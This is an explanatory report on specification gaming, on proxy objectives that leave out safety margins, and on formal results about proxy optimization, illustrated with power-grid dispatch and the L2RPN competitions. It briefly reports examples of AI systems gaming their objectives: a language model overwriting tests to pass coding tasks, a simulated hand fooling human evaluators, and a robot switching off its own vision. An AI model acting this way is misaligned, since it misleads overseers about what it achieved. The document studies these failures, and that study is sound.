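# Proxy objectives that leave out safety margins: specification gaming in power grids, simulated robots and AI agents

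## What does it mean for an objective to leave out a safety margin?

A safety margin is the distance between a system's present state and the point where damage or failure begins. A power line has one when it carries less current than it can bear, and a drone has one when its battery holds more charge than it needs to fly home. People who run such systems keep margins partly because of written rules and partly out of habit. When they give the work to an AI, they also give it an objective, which is a number (a reward or a score) that its training or instructions direct it to maximize. Designers rarely manage to include everything they want in that number. If the number doesn't depend on the margin, the AI can use up the margin while improving its score.

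Researchers classify this as specification gaming, a broad term for behaviour that meets the written objective without achieving its purpose.

### Objectives, proxies and policies

Many of the systems in this report learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, illustrates this with a robot that cleans a house. The robot tries out actions rather than following a hand-written route to the sink. Its reward goes up when a mug gets closer to the sink and down when the mug breaks. Over many attempts, the learning algorithm adjusts the robot's policy, the rule for choosing an action in each situation, to raise the total reward over the long run.

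The owners of a house want a robot to keep it clean, with everything where it belongs. This intended objective includes much that they would never think to write down. It is hard to measure whether everything is where it belongs, so a designer might have the robot minimize visible clutter instead. Visible clutter is then a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for the intended one. Dharna and colleagues point out that such a robot may end up hiding things in the wrong cabinets and under the tables.

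Suppose the designer notices this and rewards the robot for each item it returns to its proper place, with a bonus for speed. The highest-scoring policy may now drive the robot at full speed past a shelf of wine glasses with a centimetre to spare, where a person would leave a hand's width. Every item goes where it should and nothing breaks, so the owners have no complaint, but a chair left slightly out of place can then cause a collision. The clearance is an omitted quantity, meaning that the owners care about it but the proxy does not depend on it. Because the clearance is a safety margin, the owners may not notice the omission until something unexpected happens.

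The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that earns reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low.

### Specification gaming and reward hacking

*Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), gives the usual definition of the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its leading example is a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

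In that post, Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward, so a designer can leave something out of either. They also concede that no objective test separates gaming from welcome ingenuity. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played a move that astonished experts and turned out to be brilliant, and the same kind of search produced the flipped block. Similarly, a controller that runs a machine closer to its limits than any human operator would dare might have found a real efficiency, or it might be using up a reserve that the operators wanted to keep. Operators can't tell which from the score alone, because they also need to know what the reserve was for.

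"Reward hacking" is a messier term. In its simplest use it means specification gaming by a system that someone trains or scores with a reward, but authors draw the boundary in different places:

- Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, use it for clever, easy solutions that pervert the designer's intent, such as a cleaning robot that switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess. They have a different name, "negative side effects", for harm to things the objective ignores. In their vocabulary a lost safety margin would usually be a side effect.
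- *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) first equates reward hacking with specification gaming and then lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking.
- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) associates reward hacking with training, and uses "specification gaming" for what a finished model does in deployment.
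- Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, give a formal definition, under which optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the best argument that the difference matters. A language model that cheats on a coding task by overwriting the tests may have learned to do so from a faulty training reward, or in some other way, such as from documents that describe such cheating. Fixing the reward would help only if the reward caused the cheating.

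### Four faults that look alike

A high score with a bad outcome can come from several different mistakes.

- A quantity is missing from the objective. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a puzzle in which the agent gets reward only for reaching a goal. A separate performance measure also deducts 5 points for a box stuck against a wall and 10 for a box in a corner, since such moves are irreversible.
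- A quantity is present with the wrong weight. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that knocks over a vase because the vase stands in its path, and note that the designer can penalize this. If the penalty is 1 point and the shortcut is worth 2, the vase still breaks.
- The system can fool a sensor or a judge. In an experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, human evaluators judged whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding it.
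- The simulator permits the impossible. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, as Krakovna and colleagues also report.

The gridworld box and the vase with too small a penalty are very different faults in practice, even though a missing quantity is mathematically the same as one with a weight of zero. A designer who has written down a penalty for broken vases knows that vases matter and can raise the penalty when vases break, but a designer who never thought of vases has no number to adjust. The other two faults need different repairs, better measurement for the hand and better physics for the walker, and neither would help with a margin that the reward never included.

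One failure can combine several faults. For example, if components never break in a simulator, a controller trained in it has no incentive to keep a reserve against breakage. This is true even if the objective heavily penalizes the resulting damage, because the penalty is never triggered during training.

### When the reward is right and the learned goal is wrong

Goal misgeneralisation can look much the same from outside. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on a simple platform game called CoinRun. The coin was worth 10 points and everything else was worth nothing, as the designers intended. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging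 obstacles as competently as before.

One way to tell the two problems apart is to check the score during the bad behaviour. The coin agent scores badly. So does an agent that Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained alongside an expert partner that visited coloured spheres in the correct order. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward. When an objective omits a quantity, the score stays high because the objective has no term that would lower it.

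The remedies differ too. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went after the coin far more reliably. More varied training would not teach a drone rewarded only for coverage to save its battery, unless a flat battery reduced its coverage in some of the new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that both problems can occur together, when a designer writes an imperfect goal and the system then generalizes badly from it.

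An experiment by Shah and colleagues is a borderline case of an objective that leaves out a safety margin. An agent was rewarded for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing, so the best long-run policy was to leave some alone. As the agent got better at chopping, though, it cleared its surroundings completely in most runs, went through a long stretch of almost no reward, and only then learned to hold back. In versions where no tree could grow back once the last one was gone, it still cut them all down, and the loss was permanent. The standing trees work rather like a safety margin, and the objective does depend on them, through future reward. The agent cut them down anyway because nothing in its experience up to that point had shown that leaving some would bring more reward later. Where trees could grow back, the collapse in reward eventually corrected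 the agent, which couldn't have happened if its reward had no connection to the trees.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind proxy failures is known as Goodhart's law. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the idea into four mechanisms.

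In regressional Goodhart, choosing the cases with the highest proxy values also selects for error in the proxy, so the true value tends to be lower than the proxy suggests. In extremal Goodhart, pushing the proxy to extreme values takes the system outside the range where the old relation between proxy and goal holds. In causal Goodhart, the intervention changes that relation, as when someone uses wind measurements to site windmills and then builds so many that they slow the wind. Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different aims, like the people in a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

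An omitted safety margin fits most naturally under the extremal heading, and Manheim and Garrabrant supply the link. They discuss a case in which the goal has several causes and the metric relates to only some of them. In simplified form,

G = M + X,

where G is the goal, M is the metric and X is whatever the metric leaves out. If X behaves like ordinary random error, leaving it out only makes the metric noisier, and the result is a worse case of regressional Goodhart. If X is nonlinear, they class the result as a change of regime, which is a form of extremal Goodhart. A safety margin is about as nonlinear as a quantity can be. While the margin is wide, a little more or less of it hardly matters, so X is nearly constant and M tracks G very well. Close to the edge, X falls off a cliff.

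That argument rests on the general structure of the problem, so a particular failure still needs its own diagnosis. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against assigning one of the four labels from symptoms alone in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models. A good score with a bad result could fit any of the four.

### Why margins are easy to leave out

Designers leave some things out of an objective because there are too many to list. Amodei and colleagues note that a room may contain too many kinds of "vase" for a designer to identify each one and penalize breaking it. Safety margins pose a further difficulty because they look like waste in ordinary data.

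Take a spare generator that costs 1 unit a day to keep running. Suppose that on any given day there is a 1 in 2,000 chance of a breakdown, and that the spare then prevents 10,000 units of damage. On average the spare is worth 5 units a day, five times what it costs. But a designer who works from 200 days of records has about a 90% chance of finding no breakdown in them at all. In those records the spare is pure expense, and an objective built to match them would reward switching it off. Even ten years of records would miss the event about one time in six. (The figures are invented, but any protection against rare events has this structure.)

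Human organisations have the same problem without any AI. In a 1997 paper, the safety scientist Jens Rasmussen described how pressure to save effort and money pushes everyday work towards the limits of safe operation. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a web summary of that paper, stresses the role of redundancy. When several defences back each other up, a single violation has no visible effect, so the defences erode unnoticed until a normal variation causes an accident. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a later simulation study, reproduced this drift. Under pressure for better performance, the simulated organisations ended up "flirting with the margin".

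Workers in such an organisation may feel uneasy about a shortcut or remember the last accident, but a learning algorithm has only the reward and the situations that its designers chose. Penalising accidents does not solve this problem if they almost never occur in training. To protect the margin, the designers have to score it directly, impose it as a limit, or make the rare event common enough in training for the penalty to affect what the algorithm learns. Each of these requires someone to have thought of the margin.

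## Why does optimization use up what the objective leaves out?

An objective that ignores a safety margin gives a system no reason to protect the margin, but no obvious reason to destroy it either. A drone rewarded only for coverage, for example, gains nothing from a flat battery in itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained why margins tend to disappear anyway, in a contribution to an online discussion reproduced on the wiki of the research organisation AI Impacts. When a system optimizes a function of many variables and the objective depends on only some of them, Russell wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

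The drone's battery is an unconstrained variable of this kind. The drone could have used any charge left at the end of the day to hover over users, so a policy that keeps a reserve scores lower than one that uses it. Other margins lower the score by adding expense or delay. A spare generator costs money, and a robot that keeps well away from the wine glasses takes a longer path.

### Attributes that share a resource

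Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model of this competition. They describe the state of the world by a list of numbers called attributes. Each attribute measures something that people care about and want more of. The model has four other parts:

- True utility depends on all the attributes and rises whenever any one of them rises. It plays the role of the intended objective.
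- The proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and rises whenever any one of those rises.
- Each attribute has a lower bound, a level below which it cannot fall.
- A cost function combines all the attributes, and only states within a fixed cost limit are possible. Raising any attribute raises the cost, so at some point more of one thing means less of another.

A robot, which stands for any AI system, then moves the world through possible states until the proxy reaches its maximum. The model includes no assumption about which states the robot passes through on the way.

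By their first theorem, if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there.

The proof starts by supposing that the robot has settled on a state where an omitted attribute, such as the battery reserve, is still above its lower bound. Lowering the reserve slightly would not change the proxy, which does not depend on it, but would free some resources, because every attribute uses them. With those resources, a small enough increase in an attribute that the proxy does include, such as coverage, is always possible, and it raises the proxy. The new state is possible and scores higher, so the robot cannot have finished optimizing at the old one.

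This argument holds however much people value the reserve. If the proxy omits an attribute, optimization drives it to its lower bound, even if it matters a thousand times more than everything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't find the theorem surprising, and they add that the final state may not be bad.

### An example with numbers

Their worked example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is the sum,

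U = A + B + C + D,

and a limit on users' attention and screen space requires that

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

The last two attributes are hard to measure, so the designers use only the first two. Take the proxy to be A + B, and set every lower bound at zero. (The bounds matter, because a sum of squares makes −3 as expensive as 3. The example meets the model's assumption about cost only while no attribute is negative.)

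Suppose the system starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), with plenty of diversity and well-being. True utility is 16. The squares add up to 80, so some capacity is unused. The proxy is highest when A and B are both √50, or about 7.07, which uses the entire limit and leaves nothing for C and D. The table follows one route from the start to that point.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy, A + B | Omitted part, C + D | True utility |
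|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 7.5 | 12 | 19.5 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

The first step only takes up the unused capacity. After that the system has to take resources from C and D, which at first raises true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true utility gained for each unit of resource spent on it. Here, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). At the start it is 0.25 for A and about 0.08 for C, so a unit of resource adds three times as much true utility in A. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 0.1, and no trade can improve on a true utility of 20. Every further trade lowers true utility, but the system keeps taking from C and D because the proxy still rises.

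The trades get worse towards the end. Between the last two rows of the table, the proxy rises by only about 1%, while true utility falls by almost 2, about a third of its total loss from the peak of 20. Designers who watched only the score would see it levelling off and might conclude that little was happening. They could have kept one unit each of diversity and well-being by giving up about 1% of the score. Keeping those units lowers the score so little because the resource limit uses squares, and it could lower the score much more under another limit. But a system that optimizes only the proxy will use them up however small the gain.

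If the system starts from (2, 2, 2, 2) instead, optimization ends in the same place, with diversity and well-being at zero, but the designers' true utility rises from 8 to 14.1. The starting state used only 16 of the 100 available units, so the system could use the rest to increase the attributes in its objective. Whether an omission does harm therefore depends partly on how much there was to lose at the start.

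### How bad can it get?

In this example, true utility cannot end below 14.1, because C and D cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers attributes that can go much lower. Under one condition, optimizing any continuous, increasing proxy that omits an attribute will eventually push true utility to or below any chosen level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound.

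The condition requires that, for every level u, the set of states that stay within the cost limit and have true utility of at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Informally, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the cost limit or has true utility below u. The condition does not include the lower bounds.

The proof extends the earlier one. By compactness, one of the feasible states with true utility of at least u has the highest proxy value. If the lower bound allows it, the robot can start from this best acceptable state, reduce an omitted attribute a little more, and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy value, so its true utility must be below u. A robot that keeps raising the proxy must therefore eventually push true utility below u.

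The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If it fails, then for some proxy there is a path to its highest values along which true utility keeps returning to at least u.

Diminishing returns are the natural way to satisfy this condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually approaches zero. They also assume that utility and cost are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that an extra unit of any attribute always adds at least some fixed amount to the cost. Each extra minute of drone coverage is worth less than the one before, while the reserve it uses gets scarcer.

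### Lower bounds and balance

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of the model, accepts the first theorem but argues that the second does not explain why proxies fail. Neth uses a smaller example with two attributes, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

In the best state, x and y are both about 3.32. If the proxy is x alone, optimization ends at about (4.25, 0), where true utility is 4.25. This is a loss if the starting state is (3, 3), where true utility is 6, but a small gain if it is (2, 2), where true utility is 4.

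The compactness condition holds in this example, but optimization from (2, 2) does no harm. Neth's first objection is that the theorem depends heavily on low lower bounds. It shows that optimization would be disastrous if some omitted attribute could fall far enough, but in a given case the attribute may not be able to. Moving the lower bound of y from 0 to −10 raises the highest possible x only from 4.25 to 4.32, but it lowers true utility at the end from 4.25 to about −5.7.

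Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes too much. Suppose true utility never falls below some worst level. Then the set in the condition contains every state the resource limit allows. This set is unbounded below because the condition ignores the lower bounds, so it is not compact. The theorem therefore doesn't cover any case where utility has a worst level. To show how odd this is, Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped curve that keeps utility between 0 and 1. The curve preserves the ranking of states, so the best state is still at about (3.32, 3.32), and maximizing x still leads to the same corner. The proxy fails as before, even though the compactness condition no longer holds.

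This second objection matters for safety margins because most accidents cause limited losses. A theory that required unlimited losses would not apply to a drone, which can crash only once.

In place of compactness, Neth proposes two conditions based on the idea that a good state is at least somewhat balanced.

Minimal Balance requires every state with the highest possible true utility to have at least one omitted attribute above its lower bound. By the first theorem, fully optimizing the proxy puts all the omitted attributes at their lower bounds, so under Minimal Balance it never reaches a best state. The content example satisfies this condition because its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5).

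The Actual Balance condition requires that some omitted attribute starts above its lower bound, and that every possible state with this attribute at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. Under this condition, optimization that runs to the end must leave people worse off than if they had done nothing.

Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The content system ends up doing harm from (2, 2, 6, 6), even though Actual Balance fails there because giving up diversity entirely and dividing the resource equally among the other three attributes would raise true utility from 16 to 17.3. Harm is guaranteed under the weaker requirement that the starting state be better than any state in which all the omitted attributes are at their lower bounds. The best such state has a true utility of 14.1, so (2, 2, 6, 6) meets this requirement and (2, 2, 2, 2) does not.

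Neth's conditions also require less information to apply. Compactness requires a numerical scale of utility, whereas Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, and Minimal Balance requires only that someone can identify the best ones. An operator who cannot assign a utility to a battery reserve may still be sure that flying with no reserve is worse than flying as the drone does today, whatever the coverage, and Actual Balance needs only that judgement. The judgement is often easy when people have kept up a margin deliberately, because they usually had a reason for it.

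With a numerical scale, we can also measure the loss. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the gap between the best possible state and the state that maximizes the proxy. In the content example this is 20 − 14.1, or about 5.9, and it would be worth giving up as much as that in utility to find and optimize true utility instead. Actual proxy loss compares the proxy's best state with the starting point. It is about 1.9 from (2, 2, 6, 6) and −6.1 from (2, 2, 2, 2), where a negative loss is a gain.

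### Proxies that leave nothing out

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how far it helps to repair an objective by including everything it left out. In the paper's model, researchers train an agent until its value function (the score it gives to each state of the world) resembles the human one closely enough to pass a test. The agent then optimizes the world for its own scores with more and more power. Cross and colleagues call the agent's value function catastrophic if this optimization drives expected human value down to the level of the worst state, whatever the starting conditions and the method of optimization.

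Their simplest example is a railway junction. Two trains are approaching, and the agent controls two switches. The human operators want both trains to go straight. Turning slows a train, and if both trains turn, they collide.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 |

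The agent's values are exactly right in three of the four settings. They would pass any test that tolerated disagreement on a quarter of the states, but optimizing them causes a collision.

Cross and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If there are finitely many possible states and people regard none of them as perfect, a test excludes every catastrophic value function only if it allows no disagreement at all. If people do regard some states as perfect, the test can be a little looser, because a catastrophic value function has to be wrong about every perfect state as well as about a bad one. Neither case is very reassuring in practice, because a junction with twenty switches has more than a million settings and a mistake about just one of them can be catastrophic.

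The result is worse when the world has continuous quantities. Suppose a test samples states at random and requires that the two value functions rarely differ by more than a small tolerance. Some catastrophic value function will pass, however small the tolerance and however rare the disagreement. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding a very narrow spike to the human value function at the worst state. Random samples almost never hit the spike, but a strong enough optimizer still finds it.

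These proofs show that bad proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues point out that they do not establish how likely training is to produce one, and they describe their own spike as not particularly natural. A safety margin can create the same problem in a more ordinary way. States where the margin has run out are rare in everyday data, as breakdowns were in the spare generator's records, so a value function can be badly wrong about those states and still match people's judgments almost everywhere else.

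Cross and colleagues also study "tradeoff proxies", which include every attribute and rise with each of them but weigh them against each other differently than people do. Neth had suggested these as a case that the original model leaves out. Optimizing a tradeoff proxy leads to a state on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls, but that state may be anywhere on the frontier. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the possible states are bounded, some tradeoff proxy will push human value to a given level or below if and only if the frontier contains a state where human value is that low.

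One example is an AI system that runs a restaurant and tracks both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some ways of weighing the two, the highest-scoring plan is to buy the cheapest ingredients, serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely.

In the content example, a complete objective with bad weights can do worse than an incomplete one. The frontier includes the point (10, 0, 0, 0), which has only ad revenue. By the theorem, some proxy that rises with all four attributes has its maximum there, with a true utility of 10. Leaving out diversity and well-being, with equal weights on the other two attributes, gave 14.1. Adding a margin to an objective therefore does not guarantee its safety. Tradeoff proxies can produce results as bad as the worst state only if the set of possible states has an unusual shape, which Cross and colleagues consider possible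 but not very natural.

### Hackable rewards

The models so far concern where optimization ends. Skalse and colleagues instead ask whether improving a policy according to a proxy could ever make it worse according to the true reward. If so, they call the pair of rewards hackable. More exactly, let J₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average under the first reward function (with later rewards discounted), and J₂(π) the same for the second. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ among those available such that

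J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no two policies fit this pattern, then the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner cares equally about all three rooms, so the true reward is 1 for each. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is harmless, because none of the eight possible combinations of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while having a lower true reward. If the proxy omits the bedroom as well, the pair of rewards is hackable. Cleaning only the attic then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that omissions are safe as long as everything omitted matters less in total than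 any single thing that remains.

The first proxy is safe only because the robot's choices are so limited. If the robot can act at random some of the time, it can clean the attic on half of all days and do nothing else, which earns 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The first behavior scores higher under the proxy but lower under the true reward, so the pair of rewards is now hackable.

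Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in any environment with finitely many states and actions. If a system may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected reward is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward function. If two reward functions rank policies differently, and neither gives every policy the same value, their sums increase in different directions. As long as the policy can vary a little in every direction, some small change will raise one sum and lower the other.

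Restricting the policies to those with near-maximal proxy scores, or to those with almost no randomness, does not help, because both sets still leave room for small changes in every direction. If the list of policies is finite, however, every reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor constant, though this may not be the proxy a designer had in mind.

By this standard almost any objective that ignores a safety margin is hackable, so calling an objective hackable is less informative than it sounds. The definition counts every disagreement between the two rewards, including policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward, which no training process would search for. Skalse and colleagues remark that a system is very unlikely to solve climate change in the course of learning to wash dishes, and they stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to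 cause hacking in practice. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, competition for a shared resource pushes the search towards policies where the two rewards disagree, which partly explains why hacking would occur.

### When an omission does no harm

The proofs also indicate when a designer can safely leave something out, because each of them depends on assumptions that may fail.

The simplest case is an omitted quantity that does not compete with the score. The first theorem applies only if the robot gains something by lowering the omitted attribute. If a drone's spare charge sat in a sealed emergency battery that its motors could not draw on, coverage would not depend on the reserve, so optimization would not reduce it. The objective would not protect the reserve either, so it could still change by accident.

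Sometimes the omitted quantity is waste. Neth gives an example where two attributes share a limit, x + y ≤ 5, and true utility is x + 2y. A proxy that includes only y pushes x to its lower bound, which is also the best state for true utility, because a unit of y adds twice as much utility as a unit of x and uses the same amount of the shared limit. Minimal Balance fails here. An engineer who suspects that a reserve has no purpose is in effect suggesting that the reserve is like x in this example.

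A high enough lower bound also prevents harm. In the content example, suppose that some rule or physical limit stops C and D from falling below a floor. With a floor of 1, optimizing A + B from (2, 2, 6, 6) ends at (7, 7, 1, 1), where true utility is 16, the same as at the start. With a floor of 3, true utility rises to about 18.8. The proxy is the same in both cases and still leaves out diversity and well-being.

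The system might also leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if it does, and the proxy values the other attributes just as true utility does, then every gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. Starting from (2, 2, 6, 6), true utility reaches 19.5, close to the best possible 20. Starting from (2, 2, 2, 2), it reaches about 17.6, compared with 14.1 when the system can use up C and D. They acknowledge that it is difficult to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

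Finally, optimization may stop before it does harm. All the theorems describe what happens when a system maximizes the proxy, and Neth notes that they don't show how quickly the harm arrives. On the route in the table, true utility stays at or above its starting value until the proxy is within about 1% of its maximum. On other routes, it can fall below that value much sooner. Since the model does not rule out waste, the robot could sacrifice all of C and D for a tiny gain in A and be slow to collect the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the best guarantee against the worst such robot comes from switching it off immediately. They get better guarantees by assuming that the robot wastes nothing and that people update its proxy often enough.

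Stopping in time also requires knowing when to stop. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimization turns harmful. Neth adds that the people in charge may not notice when they have passed it, because the effects may be delayed or hard to measure. Maier and colleagues have general-purpose AI in mind, where the list of things people care about has no clear end. In the content example, the best stopping point, (5, 5, 5, 5), is easy to calculate only because the example lists diversity and well-being and states what they are worth. Designers who had thought of neither could not do the calculation.

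## What happens to a power grid's margins when a controller is not scored on them?

Unlike most designers, power engineers have a nearly full list of the margins they care about. Their rules set out how much power a line may carry, how far the voltage may move and how much generating capacity must be kept in reserve. Anyone can compare a grid controller's objective with those rules to see which margins it leaves out.

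### Limits, reserves and the loss of a component

Electric current heats the line that carries it. A line's thermal limit is the largest flow it can carry without overheating. A long overload can damage the line permanently, so automatic protection disconnects it before that happens. Engineers track a line's loading, which is its flow divided by its thermal limit. A line at 75% loading has a margin of 25%.

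Voltage has to stay within a band because equipment can fail outside it. Operators control it largely through reactive power, the part of an alternating current that moves back and forth without delivering energy. A device raises the voltage around it by supplying reactive power and lowers it by absorbing reactive power. Its unused capacity to do either is also a margin.

Operators also hold generating capacity in reserve, because supply must match demand from moment to moment. Spinning reserve is the unused capacity of generators that are already running and can quickly produce more.

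These quantities describe a grid with everything in working order. When a line fails, the power it carried shifts at once to other lines, which may then exceed their limits. If protective equipment disconnects those lines too, the failure can cascade into a blackout. Operators guard against this with a rule called N-1 security, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. Engineers call such a loss a contingency. To check the rule, they calculate the power flows with each component removed in turn.

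### A dispatch that looks safe

Suppose a city needs 150 megawatts (MW). Two lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, bring in power at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and a local plant can supply the city at $50 per MWh. (The figures are invented.) If the city imports m megawatts and the local plant makes up the rest, the hourly cost in dollars is

20m + 50(150 − m) = 7,500 − 30m.

Each extra megawatt of imports saves $30 an hour, so a controller that minimizes cost will import all of the city's power. The city then pays $3,000 an hour. The lines carry 75 MW each, well within their limits, and every reading in the control room looks normal.

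If one line fails, though, all 150 MW shifts to the other. Protection soon disconnects that line too, and the city loses power. Under an N-1 secure dispatch, the city can import only as much as one line could carry alone.

| Imports | Local plant | Cost per hour | Loading of each line | Loading of the surviving line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MW | 0 MW | $3,000 | 75% | 150% |
| 110 MW | 40 MW | $4,200 | 55% | 110% |
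| 100 MW | 50 MW | $4,500 | 50% | 100% |

The dispatch in the last row also survives the loss of the local plant, since the two lines can carry 150 MW between them. The middle row costs $1,200 an hour more than the cheapest dispatch and still fails when a line does. (All three rows assume that the local plant cannot raise its output before the surviving line disconnects. A fast enough plant would make the cheap dispatch safe.)

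The secure dispatch costs an extra $1,500 an hour. Suppose that losing a line causes one hour of blackout, and that each MWh the city goes without costs it $10,000. The blackout then costs 150 × $10,000, or $1.5 million. The margin pays for itself if the chance p of a line loss in any given hour satisfies

p × 1,500,000 > 1,500,

which means a chance of more than 1 in 1,000. That is about one failure every six weeks, which would be a lot for a well-kept pair of lines. But the break-even point depends heavily on how long the blackout lasts. At twelve hours it falls to 1 in 12,000, or about one failure every 500 days.

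A controller that drops the margin might have found a real saving. If the true chance of a failure is 1 in 100,000, the city is paying $1,500 an hour to avoid an expected loss of $15, or $180 if the blackout would last twelve hours. But the cost formula leaves out the chance of a failure, so a controller that minimizes that cost will import everything whether a line fails once in a century or once a day. A test in which no line fails would show only the money saved.

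N-1 security does not depend on p either, but it errs toward caution. Operators treat it as a constraint and meet it whatever the cost, so they don't have to estimate the probability of each failure.

### Competitions that scored margins

The best-known tests of learned grid controllers are the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, which the French grid operator RTE started in 2019 and which take place entirely in simulation. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) describes the first one, which used a small grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Agents acted every five simulated minutes in scenarios of one to three days.

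The environment handled much of an operator's job by setting how much power each generator produced and each customer used, so an agent never had to choose between a cheap import and an expensive local plant. The agent could change only the grid's topology, by switching lines on or off and changing how equipment connected inside each substation. It could simulate an action before taking it. The environment included no contingencies, because on such a small grid they would usually have left the agent with no solution.

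The scoring formula rewarded margins directly. If a line's loading is ρ, the line contributed

1 − ρ²

to the score at each step, or zero if it was overloaded. Relieving a busy line counted for more than relieving a quiet one: a fall from 90% to 80% loading added 0.17, and a fall from 30% to 20% added 0.05. An illegal action scored zero for that step, and a cascading failure scored zero for the whole scenario.

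In the invented city, this formula gives the cheap dispatch 0.875 and the secure one 1.5. The formula has no term for line failures, but it scores the secure dispatch higher because it rewards spare capacity on the lines, which often lets a grid survive a later failure. But present margin is only a proxy for N-1 security. A single 200 MW line that imports 100 MW also has a loading of 50%, and if it fails, the city loses two thirds of its supply.

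Three teams finished all ten test scenarios. One of their agents left the grid alone as long as every line was below 80% loading, and made cautious changes otherwise. Its topology kept drifting away from the reference topology, the original layout with every line in service. The score had no term for this drift, and Marot and colleagues suspected that it might do harm in long scenarios. They then ran a larger batch of month-long scenarios, and every agent they examined failed some of them. The drifting agent failed 5, fewer than the two others, which failed 9 and 11, so the drift does not explain the failures.

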